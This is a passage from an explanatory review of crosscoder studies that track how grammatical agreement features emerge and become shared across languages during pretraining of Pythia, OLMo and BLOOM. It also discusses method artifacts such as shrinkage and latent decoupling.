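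OLMo's main comparison starts late, so it is a weak test of the early shift. The model's accuracy had already improved by 2B tokens, and the paper has no labelled list for that checkpoint. OLMo could have gone through the same change from word endings to general categories before 4B, but its list doesn't support a continued rise in abstraction over the remaining three trillion tokens.

### BLOOM: from one language to several

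A model trained on many languages doesn't necessarily share grammar between them. When Mueller and colleagues trained an older kind of network on five languages at once, it scored 3 to 9 percentage points lower on agreement than networks trained on one language each.

In BLOOM, Bayazit and colleagues find that early features often serve one language. An English-only feature for main verbs has 78% of its effect at 6B tokens. They write that the cross-lingual features at this stage detect punctuation, which is easy to share across languages, and that language-specific features later merge into cross-lingual ones for grammar and meaning. One feature responds to words for "boss" in several languages, including "chief" and "jefe". The team thinks it ranks highly because that noun is common in the test sentences, which would mean that the choice of test affects which features the method finds.

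The lists from the paired crosscoders allow a rough check on when the change happens. The table counts how many of the labelled features with the highest effects on the English and French CLAMS items were active in only one language.

| Checkpoints compared | Specific to the earlier | Shared by both | Specific to the later |
|---|---|---|---|
| 550M and 6B | 5 of 6 | 3 of 4 | 0 of 5 |
| 6B and 55B | 2 of 4 | 1 of 6 | 0 of 1 |
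| 55B and 341B | 0 of 1 | 1 of 7 | 0 of 2 |

The clearest shift from features for a single language to features shared across languages comes between 550M and 6B tokens, within the first 2% of training. At 550M, the lists include separate features for the French word "et" and for French head nouns. By 6B, they include new features for relative pronouns and for verbs of liking, each active in five languages. Accuracy on the agreement tests also jumps at 6B. The two features specific to 341B respond only to newlines and sentence boundaries.

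The three-way crosscoder also places some shared grammar earlier than the paper's account does. It has a feature for plural nouns, the property the tests measure, that is active in all six languages, including Arabic and Hindi. 83% of its effect falls at 6B, when sharing was limited to punctuation according to the paper's account. The paper's example of a cross-lingual feature from the final stages detects patterns such as an adjective followed by a preposition. Its RelIE is [0.32, 0.31, 0.37], so it was almost as important at 6B as at the end.

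The single-language features do not always disappear into the general ones. In the comparison between 55B and 341B, a feature for the English word "that" still has 35% of its effect at 341B, alongside a feature for relative pronouns in five languages. The model seems to keep both the specialised feature and the general one, so "merging" is too strong a word for this case.

### What the languages share at the end

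Bayazit and colleagues also directly measured how many features languages share. For each language in MultiBLiMP, they took the ten features with the highest effect on agreement and counted how many appeared in another language's top ten. For number agreement, the overlap is moderate at 6B and dips slightly at 55B among English, French, Spanish and Portuguese. By 341B it is much higher, especially among these four, even though accuracy is about the same as at 55B.

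They interpret the high overlap as a sign of shared syntactic patterns. The published lists of labelled features for English and French support this less than the overlap counts suggest. The two lists share nine features specific to 341B. Two detect punctuation or brackets, and the other seven have no interpretation. The lists share no features specific to 55B, which fits the dip.

This comes from reading the lists, not from recounting the overlap. The lists may mix different kinds of agreement, since they include several features for pronouns such as "they" and the plural "you", while the dip and rise described above are for number only. The rise in sharing looks real, but nobody could describe most of the features that English and French share at the end. They may represent an abstract grammatical property that has no simple name, or they may track something unrelated to syntax.

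#### Hindi and Arabic

Overlap stays low for Hindi and Arabic even at 341B tokens. Bayazit and colleagues suggest two possible causes, the languages' richer agreement systems and the small amount of BLOOM's training text in them. Bayazit presents these as alternatives in her Bluesky thread. By the paper's figures, Hindi makes up 2% and Arabic 5% of the text in BLOOM's ten most common languages.

The Hindi features fit the first explanation. All 16 that the annotators could interpret are active only in Hindi. They include features for possessive markers, verb endings and markers of aspect, which show whether an action is habitual or complete. In Hindi, aspect affects whether a verb agrees with its subject or its object, a complication absent from the English and French agreement tests. The paper attributes most of Hindi's overlap with other languages to punctuation and brackets. But the Hindi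 list shares only two features with the English and French lists, neither of which has an interpretation, and there are no such lists for the other languages.

Jumelet and colleagues explain that an Arabic verb doesn't take a plural form when it comes before its subject, and when it comes after, it agrees in number only with human subjects. A feature that only marks plural nouns is therefore less useful in Arabic than in Spanish.

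The team supports the second explanation with the comparison of 55B and 341B, in which Arabic shares more features than Hindi. Hindi, unlike Arabic, is related to the four European languages, so the larger amount of Arabic text is a plausible reason. But scarcity can't be the whole explanation for Arabic's lower overlap. *BLOOM* lists 75 gigabytes of Arabic and 79 of Portuguese, which is among the languages with high overlap. Portuguese has the advantage of sharing an alphabet and much of its grammar with French and Spanish. Hindi has only 25 gigabytes of text, a different script and a more complex agreement system, and the available comparisons can't separate the effects of these differences.

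## Do other studies agree, and where do the authors want to take the method?

In September 2025, the same month as Bayazit and colleagues' preprint, a group in Shanghai released *Evolution of Concepts in Language Model Pre-Training* (Ge, Shu and colleagues, 2025), a study built on the same idea. They trained crosscoders on checkpoints of Pythia and also found that simple features tend to come before complex ones. The two groups seem to have worked independently, which makes their agreement more informative. Ge and colleagues write that, to their knowledge, their study is the first of its kind. The published version of Bayazit's paper doesn't cite it and describes earlier crosscoder work as limited to changes after pretraining.

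### A finer timeline for Pythia

Bayazit compared two or three checkpoints at a time, in three families of models. Ge and colleagues put 32 checkpoints into each crosscoder but studied only Pythia, using one model smaller than Bayazit's (160 million parameters) and one larger (6.9 billion). Twenty of the 32 checkpoints come from the first 7% of training. Ge's team judged a feature's presence by the length of its decoder vector, which is also the basis of RelDec, whereas Bayazit selected features for their effect on agreement.

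Ge and colleagues date events in training steps. At about 2 million tokens a step, the two timelines fit together as follows.

| Tokens | Step | Event |
|---|---|---|
| 128M | 64 | Bayazit's first Pythia checkpoint |
| 1B | 512 | Bayazit's second checkpoint |
| 2B | 1,000 | Most of Ge's features begin to form |
| 4B | 2,000 | Bayazit's third checkpoint |
| 2B–10B | 1,000–5,000 | Features that depend on the previous token appear |
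| 20B–200B | 10,000–100,000 | Most features for repeated text and for particular contexts appear |
| 286B | 143,000 | Training ends |

At about 2B tokens, most features also change direction sharply, ending up nearly perpendicular to where they pointed before. Bayazit's 1B and 4B checkpoints lie on either side of this change. The change is consistent with her crosscoder for those two checkpoints, in which 14 of the 18 listed features count as specific to one checkpoint.

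But Bayazit also found features at 128M tokens, well before most of Ge's features form. Some of them may need no learning. Even an untrained model gives each token its own random list of numbers, so a feature can single out "-ese" from the start. Ge and colleagues found features that exist at initialization and later fade. They also found that at first the model learns almost nothing except how often tokens and pairs of tokens occur. If the tokenizer splits "vans" into "v" and "ans", a model that has learned only pairs can use just "ans" to predict the verb. That would explain why early agreement features detect word endings, although neither group tested the link.

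The evidence that later features are more complex is modest. Ge and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 4 rate the complexity of 100 randomly chosen features from 1 (a single word) to 5 (a theme that unites diverse contexts). The correlation between a feature's rating and when it peaked was r = 0.309, so timing accounts for about 10% of the variation. The order is clearer among features that the team identified by fixed rules. Features that depend on the previous token appear first, and most induction features, which help the model continue a repeated sequence, appear after 20B tokens. This supports Bayazit's view that features keep developing after accuracy on agreement has levelled off. It doesn't show that grammatical features become more abstract, since copying a repeated sequence has little to do with grammar.

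Ge and colleagues also studied subject-verb agreement in the 160M model, with sentences such as "The teachers near the desk are". Features for plural nouns emerged first, followed by one for phrases attached to the subject, such as "near the desk", and two that mark where such a phrase ends. Each of the three phrase features was the largest contributor at some point in training. The emergence of plural features before phrase features matches the accuracy of Bayazit's Pythia, which handled irregular plural subjects before it could handle a distracting noun. It also lends some support to the idea that her late preposition feature helps the model skip the second noun in "The granddaughters of every customer".

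The studies differ more on how long features last. In Ge's 160M model, most features, once formed, are present at over 60% of the checkpoints. A feature that forms at step 1,000 and lasts to the end of training would be present at 66% of them, so most of Ge's features must last nearly that long. In Bayazit's main Pythia comparison, 16 of 24 features are specific to one checkpoint. One reason may be that a feature can stay in the activations while its effect on grammatical agreement fades.

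Another reason may be that a crosscoder can split one feature into several that cover different periods of training, as Ge and colleagues observed. In their largest dictionary, three features respond to long repeated passages, each during a different period. Larger dictionaries contained more such features, but almost exactly one was in use at each checkpoint after step 2,000, so the model apparently had one concept throughout. Ge and colleagues call this splitting rare and find it mostly in features that are active very often. Bayazit's two detectors for regular plural nouns in OLMo, one specific to 4B tokens and the other to 33B, may be another case.

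### Shared features that look unique

The penalty that keeps the number of active features low can distort a crosscoder's results. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning*, compared the base and chat versions of Gemma 2 2B, a small Google model. They identified two ways the kind of penalty Bayazit uses can make a feature look unique to one model when both have it.

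They call the first one complete shrinkage. In a simplified case, let p be the true size of a feature's contribution at one checkpoint and q the size the crosscoder gives it. Training then minimises

(p − q)² + λq

The best q is p − λ/2, or zero if p is below λ/2. With λ = 2, a feature that contributes 4 at one checkpoint and 0.9 at another gets sizes of 3 and 0. It looks absent at the second checkpoint, although it makes 18% of its total contribution there.

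In the second, latent decoupling, the crosscoder represents one concept with different features in the two models. The penalty doesn't discourage this. A shared feature with activation f and a vector of length 1 in each model adds f × (1 + 1) to the penalty. Two single-model features that are active on the same tokens add f × 1 each, for the same total. Minder and colleagues found pairs of such features that pointed in exactly the same direction, one assigned to the base model and the other to the chat model.

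RelIE inherits both problems. Removing feature i at checkpoint c takes its activation times its decoder vector out of the layer, so

IEᵢ(c) ≈ −fᵢ × ( Dᵢ(c) · g(c) )

where g(c) is the average gradient of the score m with respect to the layer's activation. If training has shrunk Dᵢ(c) to zero, the indirect effect is zero too, and RelIE assigns the whole effect to the other checkpoints. With decoupling, each of the two features can get a RelIE of 100% at its own checkpoint.

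Bayazit's comparison with real ablations can't reveal the error, because her team ablated the crosscoder's own features. Removing a vector of length zero changes nothing, so the estimated and measured effects would agree perfectly even though both were wrong about the model.

It is unclear how many of her features this affects. In Minder's crosscoder with this penalty, most of the 3,176 features that seemed unique to the chat model failed a test of whether they were. That proportion may not apply to Pythia, because its checkpoints at 1B and 286B tokens probably differ much more than a base model and its chat version. The features most at risk are those with at least 99% of their effect at one checkpoint. They make up 7 of the 24 features in Bayazit's main Pythia list and 9 of the 23 in the OLMo list. They include Pythia's feature for regular plural nouns at 4B and its preposition feature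 at 286B.

Minder and colleagues' test, latent scaling, takes a feature's vector from the model that seems to have it and finds the multiple that best explains the other model's activations. A multiple near zero means the feature is specific to the first model. They also recommend BatchTopK, a training method that keeps only the strongest features in each batch of text and doesn't penalize vector length. With BatchTopK, the half of the features that looked most specific to the chat model removed 50% of the difference between the two models' predictions early in a reply, and the other half removed 6%. With the penalty, vector length didn't identify the important features.

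Bayazit and colleagues cite this work and thank Minder for advice on training crosscoders, but they used the penalty and report no such test. Ge's timeline is less vulnerable to this problem because Ge and colleagues chose a penalty that levels off for strong activations and checked vector lengths against separate classifiers trained to detect each feature at each checkpoint. Where a feature's vector was longer, its classifier made fewer errors, with an average correlation of −0.867.

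### Features that are hard to label

Mishra-Sharma, Bricken and colleagues report in *Insights on Crosscoder Model Diffing*, a preliminary research note from Anthropic, that features belonging to only one model can also be harder to interpret. These features were active about ten times as often as shared ones, and many responded to unrelated contexts.

The proposed cause is competition for space in the dictionary. A shared feature improves the reconstruction of two models, while an exclusive one improves only one, so it has to be active more often to be included. In a simulation with 700 true features and room for 1,024, exclusive features were active more often than shared ones. With 450 true features and room for 4,096, the difference disappeared.

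Bayazit's lists show a similar pattern. The table counts the features in her three-way comparisons that the annotators could not interpret.

| Crosscoder | Specific to one checkpoint | Shared between checkpoints |
|---|---|---|
| Pythia | 3 of 16 | 1 of 8 |
| OLMo | 4 of 16 | 0 of 7 |
| BLOOM (English and French CLAMS) | 6 of 13 | 0 of 7 |

In total, 29% of the specific features have no interpretation, compared with 5% of the shared ones. Bayazit and colleagues warn that very early checkpoints are hard to interpret, but 8 of the 13 uninterpreted specific features belong to a final checkpoint. The numbers are small, but they suggest that some of the late features nobody could name may be mixtures of unrelated patterns that the crosscoder packed together, rather than abstract concepts.

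### What the 2026 studies add

Demou, Koromilas and colleagues (2026), in *fmxcoders*, found a problem that could make features look shared when they aren't. They trained standard crosscoders on eight layers of a model, not on several checkpoints. Each feature's decoder vectors had similar lengths in every layer, as if the feature spanned all eight. But when the team blanked out one layer's input at a time, a typical feature depended on only about two layers. If the same happens with checkpoints, a crosscoder could detect a feature from the final checkpoint alone and still write it into the earlier ones. Minder's remedy, BatchTopK, doesn't prevent this, since Demou and colleagues' crosscoders already used it.

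They also found that standard crosscoders mostly learn surface patterns. In Pythia-1.4B, an AI judge classified 8,693 features as surface patterns and 399 as concepts with a shared meaning. The judge counted grammatical roles as surface patterns, so it might well have put Bayazit's plural-noun features in that category too. The result suggests that crosscoders may miss more abstract features, but it isn't evidence against the grammatical ones she found. When the team tied the layers' weights together and hid random layers during training, the crosscoder found 1,195 features with a shared meaning in the same model.

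In October 2026, He and colleagues instead fitted one dictionary to the weights of the model's output matrix at 32 checkpoints, so they needed no text to build it. The early reorganization of this matrix probably doesn't explain all of the shift Bayazit measured, because Ge and colleagues tracked features in a middle layer, without using the outputs, and still found the turning point at about 2B tokens.

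The output matrix also provides separate evidence that words become organized into categories early in training. In Pythia-160M, He and colleagues tested whether a simple classifier could recognise 35 WordNet categories, such as nouns for animals, from the matrix alone. For 33 of them, accuracy rose fastest between steps 128 and 1,000, or roughly 256M to 2B tokens.

Exactly when features emerge depends partly on how developers train a model. In models with 31 million parameters, each fourfold increase in the output matrix's learning rate halved the number of steps before the typical feature peaked, but barely changed the final loss. A feature that emerges by 4B tokens in one model may therefore emerge at a different point in a model trained with other settings.

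He and colleagues name Bayazit's and Ge's crosscoders as the methods closest to theirs, but they took their penalty from Ge and track features by vector length instead of RelIE. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability research for AI safety, cites both studies as examples of using crosscoders to find features that different models share.

### The authors' aims and cautions

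Bayazit and colleagues want to extend the analysis from single features to circuits, which are groups of components that carry out a task together, and to follow them across layers as well as over time. This matters because, in Ge's agreement results, three features take turns as the main contributor, so a researcher who tracked only one would learn little about how the model gets the verb right. Bayazit and colleagues expect the computation to become difficult for models above 7 billion parameters when there are many checkpoints to compare. They suggest processing the checkpoints one at a time and combining the results.

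They also hope that tracking how features become shared between languages will help reveal where a model serves some languages worse. To show such unfairness, researchers would have to connect weak or missing features to errors. Low overlap isn't enough, since Hindi's own features may work well.

The authors warn against treating features as stable, human-like concepts. They compare model concepts that people have no words for to the strategies of AlphaGo Zero, a Go program whose play went beyond traditional knowledge of the game.

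They also warn in their ethics statement that detailed maps of a model's internals can help safety researchers but can also help attackers design more sophisticated methods. The danger from Bayazit's published crosscoders is probably small, since they cover grammar in older models with about a billion parameters. A map of the features that make a model refuse harmful requests would be more sensitive, and Minder and colleagues found several such features in Gemma. Apart from this warning, Bayazit's published statements are about interpretability, not AI risk in general.
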